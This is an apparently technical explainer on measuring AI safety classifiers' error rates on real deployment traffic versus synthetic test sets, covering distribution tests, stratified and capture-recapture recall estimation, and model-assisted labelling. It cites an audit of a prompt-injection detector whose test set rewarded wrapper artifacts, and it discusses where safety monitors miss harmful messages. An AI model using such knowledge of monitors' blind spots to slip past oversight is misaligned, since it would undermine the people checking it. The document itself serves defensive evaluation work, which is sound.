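Testing only on synthetic conversations would have led a team to underestimate both of the probe's error rates. The probe missed 27% of harmful conversations from deployment, compared with about 8% of synthetic ones, and its false positive rate was about six times as high on deployment data. Because both rates were higher, changing the threshold couldn't bring both down to their synthetic levels.

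Some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels. A language model labelled both the training and test data, using the same process. The researchers read passages from harmful conversations that the probe had flagged but the model had labelled harmless, and many appeared to be harmful. If such mistakes are more common in deployment conversations than in synthetic ones, the real gap is smaller than the table shows. Human labels on a sample from each source would show whether they are.

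Deployment data can also overstate how often ordinary users would see false alarms. With a looser threshold, set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe flagged 6.93% of the harmless deployment conversations. At the same threshold, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real programmers' work with coding agents.

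## How can a synthetic test set be compared with deployment logs?

A company that stores its deployment traffic can check how closely a synthetic test set resembles it. Reflection AI's synthetic conversations made the company's probe look more accurate than it was on deployment data, and comparing the two sets might have shown in advance where they differed. The comparison doesn't require labeling messages as harmful or harmless, so it takes much less work than measuring errors directly. It can reveal kinds of message that the test set lacks, and it can sometimes be used to correct the score for the different mix of messages in deployment.

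### Preparing the log sample

The developer first decides which product, languages, and period the score should describe, and whether the unit is a message or a whole conversation. The choice of unit can greatly change the sample. If 10% of conversations contain 20 user messages each and the rest contain two, that 10% accounts for 53% of all user messages.

The next step is to draw a random sample from that traffic. Conversations that an existing classifier flagged are easier to collect, but they exclude everything that classifier didn't flag. The sample also has to be large enough to include less common kinds of message. A kind that makes up 0.1% of traffic has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 messages, but less than a 1% chance of being absent from a sample of 5,000.

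The developer then removes personal data, such as names, addresses and account numbers, to protect users. If a tag replaces every name in the logs while the synthetic messages keep their invented names, the tags will show up as a difference in any statistical comparison. Applying the same replacements to both sets avoids this.

Removing personal data can also remove the reason a message is harmful, such as a private person's home address, or the reason a classifier flags it by mistake. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with résumés, possibly because résumés contain so much personal information. The company should therefore run the safety classifier on the original messages inside its secure system and use the redacted copies only to compare the text.

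### Comparing one feature at a time

The simplest method is to compare the two sets on topic, language, length and number of turns, one at a time. To compare topics, the developer has to sort both sets by the same scheme, for example by clustering all the messages together and counting how many from each set fall in each cluster. Comparing two random halves of the log sample in the same way shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.

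Tamkin and colleagues compared the topics of conversations on Claude.ai with those in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations in all three, but the other common uses differed markedly. A synthetic test set with the same mix of topics as WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M would therefore have the wrong mix for Claude.ai.

A test set can match the logs on each feature separately but differ in how the features combine. Suppose half the messages in each set are in Spanish and half are long. If the Spanish messages are the long ones in the logs but the short ones in the test set, the test set contains no long Spanish messages, even though they make up half the traffic.

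*Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports a possible case of this in synthetic records of fatal road crashes. Rafe and Das generated the records from 110,001 real US ones, using conventional statistical methods rather than a language model. One method, a Gaussian copula, reproduces the distribution of each variable and the rank correlations between variables. Its records passed separate tests on weather, light, rural or urban location, and severity of injury, with p-values from 0.13 to 0.93. A test on all the variables together gave a p-value of 0.105, which means that about one in ten random shufflings of the "real" and "synthetic" labels produced a difference at least as large as the one observed.

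Rafe and Das interpret this as a sign that the copula distorts how the variables combine. The evidence is weak, because 0.105 is above the usual cutoff of 0.05 and only slightly below the 0.130 for weather alone. The study illustrates how separate checks could miss a mismatch, but it doesn't prove that they did.

### Comparing whole distributions

The two-sample classifier test looks for any difference that a model can learn. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

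1. Take equal numbers of log messages and test items, and label each one with its source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare that accuracy with what chance would produce.

If the two sets come from the same distribution, the expected accuracy is 50%. With n held-out messages, accuracy is then roughly normally distributed with variance 1/(4n). For 1,000 messages, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so accuracy would exceed 52.6% by chance only about 5% of the time.

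Accuracy near 50% doesn't prove the sets match. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, if the trained classifier's true accuracy is 53%, the test detects the difference 60% of the time with 1,000 held-out messages and 98% of the time with 4,000. A weak classifier may also miss a difference a stronger one would find.

A classifier can tell the two sets apart just because they contain different proportions of harmful messages. If half the test items are harmful but almost no log messages are, a classifier that assigns every harmful message to the test set and the rest to the logs will be about 75% accurate, even if the harmless messages match perfectly. It makes more sense to compare the logs, which are nearly all harmless, with only the harmless test items. Comparing the harmful items requires a collection of harmful messages from real traffic, which is much harder to obtain.

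Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) doesn't require training a classifier. It uses a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two messages are, usually by comparing their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content). With "log" and "test" for messages from each set,

MMD² = average k(log, log) + average k(test, test) − 2 × average k(log, test)

Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 between two log messages, 0.50 between two test items and 0.25 between a log message and a test item. MMD² is then 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30. The test items are more alike than the log messages, as expected from a repetitive generator. If both sets came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to zero. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard estimate, which leaves out each message's similarity to itself. To judge whether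 the result could be due to chance, the developer shuffles the source labels many times and recalculates MMD² each time.

A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) of zero guarantees identical distributions only for certain kernels, called characteristic, as *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) notes. Even then, the guarantee covers only the embeddings. If the embeddings don't capture spelling mistakes, MMD can't detect that real users make more of them. Lopez-Paz and Oquab add that MMD's units are hard to interpret, whereas the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart is a familiar quantity, and that classifier's most confident predictions show where the sets differ.

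*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) criticizes the classifier test because it uses some of the data for training, so it can't calculate the result from the whole sample, and because it can miss real differences. These weren't serious handicaps in Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, which compared machine-learning papers from five pairs of subject areas, with 138 to 394 held-out examples per pair. The classifier test detected the difference every time, while a standard version of MMD detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pair.

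*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways in which generated text can differ from human text. The generator may write things that people rarely would, which in an audit means that the test contains unrealistic messages. It may also fail to write things that people do, in which case the test lacks some real messages.

To calculate MAUVE, the developer embeds all the messages, groups them into clusters, and counts the share of each set in each cluster. P(j) is the share of log messages in cluster j, and Q(j) is the share of test items. A natural measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

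KL(P|Q) = Σ P(j) × log(P(j) / Q(j))

but this is infinite if any cluster contains log messages and no test items. MAUVE therefore compares each set with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ is between 0 and 1. Each value of λ gives one point on a curve:

(exp(−c × KL(Q|R)), exp(−c × KL(P|R)))

The constant c sets the scale. The first coordinate falls when the test contains unrealistic messages, and the second falls when it lacks real ones. MAUVE is the area under the curve. It equals 1 if the two sets have the same share of messages in every cluster, and gets closer to 0 as they differ more.

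Pillutla and colleagues designed MAUVE to compare text generators, using web pages, news and stories. An auditor of a safety test will usually learn more from each cluster's share of the messages than from the final MAUVE score, because the shares show which kinds of message the test lacks.

### Why easy separation doesn't settle the error rates

A two-sample classifier will often separate synthetic messages from real ones easily, if only by their length or polish. The safety classifier may still make the same share of mistakes on both. If the best possible two-sample classifier has an accuracy of a, and the same labelling rule applies to both sets, then

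difference in the safety classifier's accuracy ≤ 2a − 1

At 53%, the limit is 6 percentage points. At 100%, it is 100 points, so with perfect separation the difference in accuracy could be zero or very large. The limit applies only to accuracy over all messages. Recall can differ by much more, because harmful messages are such a small share of traffic that they hardly affect the comparison.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited the 5,000 examples they had used to test their own prompt-injection detector. About two thirds of the examples were texts placed inside one of five fixed wrappers, stock passages that imitate an exchange with a software tool. Nearly all of those texts also appeared in the test without a wrapper, so the researchers could compare results on the same text with and without one. The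 table shows the share of texts flagged.

| Detector | Harmless, no wrapper | Harmless, wrapped | Attacks, no wrapper | Attacks, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 5.8% | 5.8% | 42.6% | 67.6% |
| Full pipeline | 21.2% | 3.2% | 86.0% | 98.0% |

A two-sample classifier could distinguish wrapped from unwrapped texts perfectly. But the wrapper's effect on error rates varied. It lowered the pipeline's false positive rate by 18 points and left the rules' unchanged. It also raised the rules' recall by 25 points, partly because the attack wrappers contained suspicious phrases of their own. A developer therefore can't infer much about the effect on any particular error rate from how easily the two sets can be separated. To find out whether a difference matters, the developer can add it to the test items or remove it, then rerun the safety classifier.

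### Tracing where test items came from

The same audit shows why developers should check the origins of their test items. Four of the five wrappers appeared only around attacks, and the other appeared only around harmless texts. A rule that looked only for the four attack wrappers was 81.1% accurate, compared with 71.1% for the rules-only detector, which has 93 patterns.

The test also contained much less independent material than its size suggests. The 5,000 examples included 3,649 distinct texts, ignoring differences in capital letters and spacing. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then grouped each original text with its copies and wrapped versions, which left only 1,286 groups. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, the pipeline's recall was 85.8% and its false positive rate 21.1%, compared with 94.8% and 11.7% on the full test. Even the lower recall may be too high, because the developers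 had access to the same data when they built the detector. The pipeline uses reference examples to recognise attacks and harmless text, and 73% of the distinct reference examples appeared word for word in the test.

Copies also distort the two-sample classifier test. If one copy of a text is in the training set and another is in the held-out set, the classifier can recognise the held-out copy without learning anything general about its source. Related texts should therefore all go in the same set. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend recording which original each derived item came from, reporting results separately by origin, and including a baseline that uses only the artifacts.

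### Weighting the test to match traffic

If the test contains every kind of message in traffic but in the wrong proportions, importance weighting can correct its score. Each test item needs a weight equal to how common such messages are in traffic divided by how common they are in the test, or P(x)/Q(x) in the notation used earlier. The two-sample classifier provides an estimate. Let c(x) be its probability that message x came from the logs, after training on n_P log messages and n_Q test items. If that probability is accurate,

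c(x) = n_P × P(x) / (n_P × P(x) + n_Q × Q(x))

Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) cancels the denominator and gives the weight:

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x) = (n_Q / n_P) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

This is the relation in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019), where the ratio of the two distributions equals the classifier's odds times a known constant. With equal numbers from each source, the constant is 1, so a test item with a 90% probability of coming from the logs has a weight of 9. The estimate of accuracy in use is then

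weighted accuracy = Σ w(x) × 1{f(x) = y} / Σ w(x)

where both sums run over the test items.

Suppose a test set has 100 pasted documents and 900 short questions, while traffic is 91% pasted documents and 9% short questions. To match traffic, each document in the test gets a weight of 0.91/0.10 = 9.1, and each short question gets a weight of 0.09/0.90 = 0.1. If the safety classifier is 80% accurate on the documents and 95% accurate on the questions, its unweighted accuracy is 93.5% and its weighted accuracy is about 81.4%.

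The corrected figure is less precise, because it depends mainly on 100 items. Effective sample size measures the loss. If the result on each item has variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² × Σw² / (Σw)², while a plain average of n items has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 8,290, so n_eff is 1,000,000 / 8,290, or about 121. The 1,000 items carry about as much information as 121 randomly drawn messages. The 95% margin of error grows from about 1.5 percentage points to about 7.

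Weighting fails when traffic contains messages unlike anything in the test. Suppose 30% of traffic is in Hindi and every test item is in English. The test then provides no evidence about accuracy on Hindi messages, however its items are weighted. If the weighted accuracy is 95% and that figure is right for the English messages, accuracy on all traffic could be anywhere from 66.5% (every Hindi message classified wrongly) to 96.5% (every one classified correctly).

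The average weight can reveal this problem. It is about 1 when the test covers all traffic, but here it would be about 0.7 because 30% of traffic has no counterpart in the test. Weighted accuracy alone does not show the problem, because its formula divides by the sum of the weights.

Artifacts can also make the correction unreliable. If the two-sample classifier identifies nearly all the synthetic items by their style, those items get weights close to zero, and a few unusual items determine the result. The developer can instead train the two-sample classifier only on features such as topic, language and length. But the correction then assumes that the safety classifier does equally well on synthetic and real messages that share those features, and this assumption is often in doubt.

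### What the logs leave out

Existing filters affect which messages the logs contain. Suppose users send 100 harmful messages, an old filter blocks 80, and the logs keep only the other 20. A new classifier catches 78 of the 80 and 6 of the 20. Its recall is 84% on all the harmful messages but 30% on those in the logs. Recording messages before the filter acts avoids this error, but it can't remove the filter's effect on users' behaviour. A user who gets a refusal may reword the request or give up. Companies also ban abusive accounts, so later logs contain fewer messages like theirs.

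Retention rules and contracts also keep some traffic out of the logs available for study. Tamkin and colleagues' usage figures cover individual users of Claude.ai and exclude business customers, including those whose agreements prevent Anthropic from retaining their data. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions study Claude usage. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, none of them from business or API customers. For the study of its coding tool, Anthropic sampled only consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. A test set that matches such a sample may still not represent the traffic of a company that builds the same model into its own product.

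### Summaries that protect users' privacy

Privacy limits who may read the messages that remain. Anthropic's Clio tool, described by Tamkin and colleagues and since renamed Anthropic Insights, lets staff study usage without reading conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio groups similar summaries into clusters, and another model gives each cluster a title and description. Clio then discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes any whose description still contains private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

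To audit a test set this way, a developer could run the test items and the logs through the same process and compare what share of each falls into each cluster. This would reveal missing topics but not artifacts, because the summaries remove most of the wording. The accuracy of the clusters is also uncertain. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 model-written conversations to the right broad category, but real ones may be harder to sort.

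In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with synthetic target conversations and found that layered privacy protections like Clio's can leak private details. They suggest Urania, a similar system with formal privacy guarantees, as an alternative.

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers against real traffic, though they didn't audit a test set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. Clusters with many flags but low ratings contained possible false positives, including security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text,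 and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

A developer could check whether a synthetic test contains enough examples of each of these kinds. However, a model produced the ratings, and it could have missed the same harmful messages as the classifiers. Clio also finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it isn't useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse.

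## How can errors on real traffic be counted when harm is rare?

Comparing a test set with the logs shows where the two differ, but measuring a classifier's error rates on real traffic requires someone to judge which logged messages are harmful. Measuring precision takes little work because a team only has to review flagged messages. To measure recall, the team also has to search through a vast number of harmless messages for the harmful ones the classifier missed.

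Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of a million messages. Reviewers read all 1,000 and judge 600 of them harmful, so precision is 60%. A random sample of 300 would have given that figure to within about 5 points. The reviewers then read 5,000 random messages from the 999,000 unflagged ones and find one that is harmful. With N for the number of unflagged messages, n for the number reviewed and k for the number found harmful,

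missed ≈ N × k / n = 999,000 × 1 / 5,000 ≈ 200

recall ≈ caught / (caught + missed) = 600 / (600 + 200) = 75%

This estimate depends on a single message. The 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, which corresponds to 5 to 1,113 missed messages. Recall could therefore be between about 35% and 99%.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many labels a random sample needs. If p is the share of unflagged messages that are harmful, estimating p to within 20% of its value takes

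n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (0.2² × p)

labels. That is about 9,500 when p is 1% and 96,000 when it is 0.1%. At the 0.02% in the example, it is about 480,000.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall, even though recall is costly to measure. A simple keyword filter they tested on comments from news sites was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

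### Sorting the unflagged messages by score

Reviewers can find more of the missed messages by looking where they are most likely to be. In stratified sampling, the team divides the unflagged messages into groups by score, reviews a random sample from each group, and adds up the estimates:

missed ≈ Σ N_h × k_h / n_h

where h stands for the group. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged messages have middling scores. Reviewers read 2,000 of these and find 30 harmful, which suggests that the classifier missed 150 in this group. They read 3,000 of the remaining 989,000 and find none. The estimated recall is then 600 / 750, or 80%.

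The 989,000 messages could include some harmful ones even though the review of 3,000 found none. When n random reviews find nothing, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Here that is 0.1%, or about 989 missed messages. Recall could therefore be as low as 600 / (600 + 150 + 989), or 35%, about the same lower limit as before. The estimate for the middle group is uncertain by only about 50 messages either way, which by itself would put recall between 75% and 86%.

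Almost all the uncertainty comes from confident misses, which are harmful messages that the classifier scores very low. To reduce the limit from 989 to 100, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 low-scoring messages without finding a harmful one. Confident misses are a particular concern for a classifier trained on synthetic data, which may give low scores to harmful requests phrased in ways the generator never used.

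For a fixed number of reviews, the estimate is most precise when each group's share of the reviews is proportional to N_h × σ_h, where N_h is the number of messages in the group and σ_h is the standard deviation of their labels. If the low-scoring group contained 100 harmful messages, it would get about 89% of the reviews under this rule. Teams don't know σ_h in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend estimating it from a small pilot sample in each group.

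In the paper's simulation, stratifying reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. On six Reddit forums, the estimated reduction was 15% to 42%. But personal attacks, the violation measured there, made up 1.5% to 7% of visible comments, so they were far more common than most harms in chatbot traffic. The Reddit confidence intervals also look too narrow. For the politics forum, 400 labels supposedly gave an estimate accurate to within about 8% of its value, but by the paper's own calculation, getting within 20% takes 1,033 labels.

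### Weighting each message by its chance of review

A team can also give every message its own chance of selection and correct for this afterwards by inverse-probability weighting:

missed ≈ Σ y_i / π_i

The sum covers the reviewed messages, where y_i is 1 if message i is harmful and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the chance that the team would select it. In the stratified example, each middle-group message had a 1 in 5 chance, so each harmful one counts as 5. Each low-scoring message had a chance of about 1 in 330, so finding one harmful message in that group would add about 330 to the estimated number of misses and reduce the estimated recall from 80% to 56%.

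The method is unbiased if the team knows every message's chance of being selected for review and none of those chances is zero. A team that saves effort by never reviewing low-scoring messages breaks the second condition, and its recall estimate is then unbiased only if none of those messages is harmful.

Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a policy. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and a small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. Violating items were 6 to 11 times as common in samples that used the risk score as in samples selected by views alone.

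In a simulation, adding the risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. But when Dobi and colleagues relied on the score too heavily, by raising it to the fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items had enormous weights. Making the score less accurate widened the interval by up to 63% but caused almost no bias. A classifier with inaccurate scores can therefore still guide the sampling, although the team will need more labels.

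### Using a second detector

Capture-recapture estimates how many harmful messages two detectors both missed. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, then check how many in a second catch are already marked. Suppose a second detector screens the same million messages and reviewers check everything it flags. The table shows the confirmed harmful messages.

| | Second detector flagged | Second detector didn't flag |
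|---|---|---|
| Classifier flagged | 320 | 280 |
| Classifier didn't flag | 80 | Unknown |

If the two detectors' successes are independent, the unknown number follows from the other three. *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) gives the standard formula, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimator:

missed by both = (only first × only second) / both = 280 × 80 / 320 = 70

The total is then 750 and the classifier's recall is 80%. This is also the share of the second detector's 400 finds that the classifier had caught. When the counts are small, a version called Chapman's estimator reduces the bias:

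total = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

where a and b are the numbers each detector found and m is the number both found.

Independence is often a poor assumption for safety classifiers because the same messages tend to be hard for all of them. Suppose traffic contains 500 plain harmful messages and 500 veiled ones. The classifier catches 90% of the plain ones and 30% of the veiled ones, or 600 in all. The second detector catches 80% and 10%, or 450. Even if their mistakes are independent within each kind, they both catch 375 of the same messages, so the classifier's estimated recall is 375 / 450, or 83%, while its true recall is 60%. Two classifiers trained on the same generator's examples could easily miss the same kinds of messages.

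For this reason, *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which used a keyword search and a semantic classifier to find relevant markets, treats its capture-recapture result only as a diagnostic. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows that the problem may not be visible in the estimate. It used three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken. When simulated losses were independent, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. When the actions that one log couldn't record were a fifth more likely to be lost from the logs, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider.

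Using a random sample as the second detector guarantees independence. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) does this for disease registries, with an accurate diagnosis for everyone in the sample. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) includes a simulation with a prevalence of 10% and a random sample of 100. Adding existing surveillance data made the interval about 16% narrower than it was with the random sample alone. But when harm is rare, a random sample contains few harmful messages. If 800 of a million messages are harmful, a random sample of 5,000 contains about four.

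### When reviewers are wrong or disagree

All these calculations assume correct labels. If reviewers mislabel 0.1% of harmless messages as harmful, they will make about five such errors in a sample of 5,000 unflagged messages. In the first example, where the sample contained one message that really was harmful, counting these five as well would lower the estimated recall from 75% to 33%. A second person can correct these errors by rechecking every message labeled harmful, which takes little work because there are so few. Harmful messages that the first reviewer missed are harder to correct for, because nobody looks at them again.

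Reviewers sometimes disagree about what the policy counts as harmful. Suppose three people review each message, and at least two called each of the 600 caught messages and the 30 harmful messages found in the middle group harmful. If all three agreed on 450 of the 600 but only 10 of the 30, counting only unanimous cases would raise the estimated recall from 80% to 90%. Borderline messages tend to have middling scores, so a stricter definition of harm removes a larger share of the misses than of the catches. A team can report recall under both definitions.

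*GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another guard model, attributes a substantial share of the model's apparent benchmark errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels, as HaloGuard's developers did for theirs. Teams need someone with more authority than the original reviewers to settle such cases. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) ranks the people who write the policy as the most trusted source of labels, followed by specialists, experienced lead reviewers and ordinary reviewers.

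Reviewers should also label messages without seeing the classifier's score. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the model's verdict, which biases human judgments towards that verdict. In a log review, this bias would make the classifier look more accurate on both flagged and unflagged messages.

### Correcting a model's labels

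A language model can label far more messages than people can, but its errors have to be removed from the count. With r for the model's recall, f for its false positive rate and θ for the true share of harmful messages, the earlier formula for a flag rate gives the share q that it marks as harmful:

q = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

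θ = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a model with a recall (r) of 90% and a false positive rate (f) of 0.1% labels all 999,000 messages that the classifier didn't flag, of which 200 are harmful. The model marks 180 of those and 999 harmless ones as harmful, 1,179 in total. If the team treated all 1,179 as harmful, it would estimate the classifier's recall at 34%. The correction recovers the true count of 200 if the team knows r and f exactly.

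However, a small error in f can greatly change the corrected number of missed messages. If people check 10,000 harmless messages and find that the model marked 10 of them, f could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the corrected number ranges from zero to nearly 800. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about rare violations, and Pinterest tunes its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

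The correction can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model with a false positive rate of about 3.2% and sets the corrected share to zero whenever the model marks a smaller share than that. In the example, this rule would put the number of missed messages at zero instead of 200.

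The correction cannot work if the model flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automatic quality check for an agent that takes food orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The underlying model's written notes often identified such problems, but they had no effect on the check's verdict. A count of zero can therefore result from how the check uses the model's output, as well as from the model failing to detect problems.

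Even a correct formula gives the wrong count if the error rates used in it are wrong. The safety classifier missed the unflagged harmful messages, so they may be hard for the labelling model too. If the labelling model's recall on these messages is 45% but the team assumes 90%, the corrected number of misses will be about half the true number.

### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

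Prediction-powered inference doesn't require separate estimates of r and f. A model labels a large random sample, people label a smaller one that the model has also labelled, and the average difference between them corrects the model's total:

θ = average model label on the large sample + average (human label − model label) on the small sample

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method and found that uncorrected model labels gave confidence intervals that missed the true value in every application it examined. In the running example, the model marks 0.118% of the unflagged messages as harmful. If people review 5,000 of these messages and find one harmful, while the model marks six, the corrected estimate is 0.118% + (1 − 6) / 5,000, or 0.018%, which is about 180 missed messages.

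In this case, though, the estimate is less certain than the one from the human labels alone, because the model's false alarms add noise. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adding a factor λ that controls how much the model's labels count:

θ = average human label + λ × (average model label on the large sample − average model label on the small sample)

Setting λ = 0 gives the human estimate, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. The best λ here is about 0.15, which narrows the interval by only 7%.

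When harm is rare and the large sample is very large, the best λ reduces the variance by a fraction roughly equal to the model's recall times its precision on the unflagged messages. Here that is 0.90 × 0.15, or 14%. If the model's precision were also 90%, the reduction would be 81%, and 5,000 human labels would give the same variance as about 26,000 without the model. That precision would require a false positive rate of about 0.002%.

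It may be more useful to have people check all 1,179 messages that the model marked. This would take fewer reviews than the random sample of 5,000 and would find 180 harmful messages, which means recall is at most 600 / 780, or 77%. The team would still need a random sample of the other messages to estimate how many harmful ones the model overlooked.

Recent studies of model judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers, show how much these corrections can help when the thing being counted is common. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to judgments of which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots tested, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, and for all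 seven judges compared, a simple random sample with the same number of human labels would have given a less variable estimate.

Their condition for a judge to be worth using is much harder to meet when harm is rare. If the judge is equally accurate on both classes, with accuracy a, and the team has plenty of labels, the corrected estimate beats the human-only one when

θ × (1 − θ) ≥ a × (1 − a) / (2a − 1)²

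The judge must be about 99% accurate if 1% of messages are harmful, and about 99.9% accurate if 0.1% are. This calculation assumes that the human-labelled messages are a random sample. Lee and colleagues recommend instead labelling more examples of the class that contributes more to the uncertainty, which is usually the harmless class when harm is rare.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on similar preference data, with human labels for 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons. The average 90% interval was 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given an interval about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. The judges were too weak to reduce the number of human labels needed.

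Prediction-powered inference can give a wrong estimate when the share of harmful messages in the human-labelled sample differs from the share in the traffic. In the running example, if half the sample were harmful, the method would estimate about 50,600 missed messages instead of 200. Rogan–Gladen would still be correct because it requires only that the model's error rates within each class stay the same, as Lee and colleagues show.

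Those error rates do change in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well a judge distinguished right from wrong answers to biology questions, using recall minus the false positive rate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the figure was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Applying one model's error rates to both could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model is worse. By the same reasoning, a team shouldn't use a labelling model's error rates on synthetic messages to correct counts from real traffic.

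### Shadow deployments, appeals and planted messages

In a shadow deployment, like Anthropic's, the classifier's decisions can't affect what users send, so the log is cleaner for these methods. The team can also compare two classifiers' recall by reviewing only the messages that at least one flagged, without estimating how much harm both missed. If one catches 600 harmful messages and the other catches 660 in the same traffic, the second classifier's recall is 1.1 times the first's, whatever the total number of harmful messages.

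User appeals are a biased sample of a classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 400 messages and correctly blocks 600. If 10% of the users with wrongly blocked messages appeal, and 2% of the others do, the company gets 40 justified appeals and 12 unjustified ones. That makes 77% of the appeals justified, although only 40% of the blocks were wrong. The team can use appeals to find a kind of false alarm it hadn't noticed, but not to find missed harm, because nobody appeals when a message gets through.

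User reports can reveal some missed harm, but they are also biased. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the share of views that went to violating content, and they note that some users don't report content they were looking for. The same is probably true of chatbots, where the person who receives a harmful answer is often the one who asked for it.

A team can also plant known harmful messages in the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers catch 80 out of 100, the team can divide the number of harmful messages found in the logs by 0.8 to allow for those the reviewers missed. Sending planted messages through the live system can also expose technical faults, such as a template that cuts off the end of a long message. The team has to exclude planted messages from its counts of real harm.

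As with synthetic data, a classifier's recall on planted messages predicts its recall on real traffic only if the planted messages are as hard to recognise as real harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues studied an agent in commercial use, but a program generated the conversations, so the quality check may miss a different share of defects with real customers. Reviewers may also recognise a planted message by its style. A team can reduce both problems by basing planted messages on harmful ones from its own logs, especially those the classifier missed. These messages still leave out kinds of harm that nobody has found yet.

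## Can better synthetic data close the gap?

Developers can address the weaknesses of synthetic data by changing how they train the classifier or by generating better examples. Changes to training have helped little so far, since none of the seven standard remedies Fomin tested came close to closing the gap on unseen sources. Better data has sometimes worked well. For example, Google's older probe design missed far fewer long attacks once its training set included long prompts.

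### Designing against clean, uniform prompts

*HaloGuard 1.0*, the technical report on Astroware's guard model for user prompts, states that generated prompts tend to be tidy and similar to one another, which makes them unlike real traffic and inflates apparent accuracy. The developers tried to prevent this throughout the pipeline that produced their 1.26 million records.

The pipeline starts from a written policy of 46 parts, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. It requests examples for each subcategory separately, because a generator asked only for "violence" tends to repeat a few typical scenarios. The entry on arson lists words that both arsonists and innocent people use, such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern". It also lists legitimate uses that a classifier might confuse with arson, such as analysing a fire investigation report.

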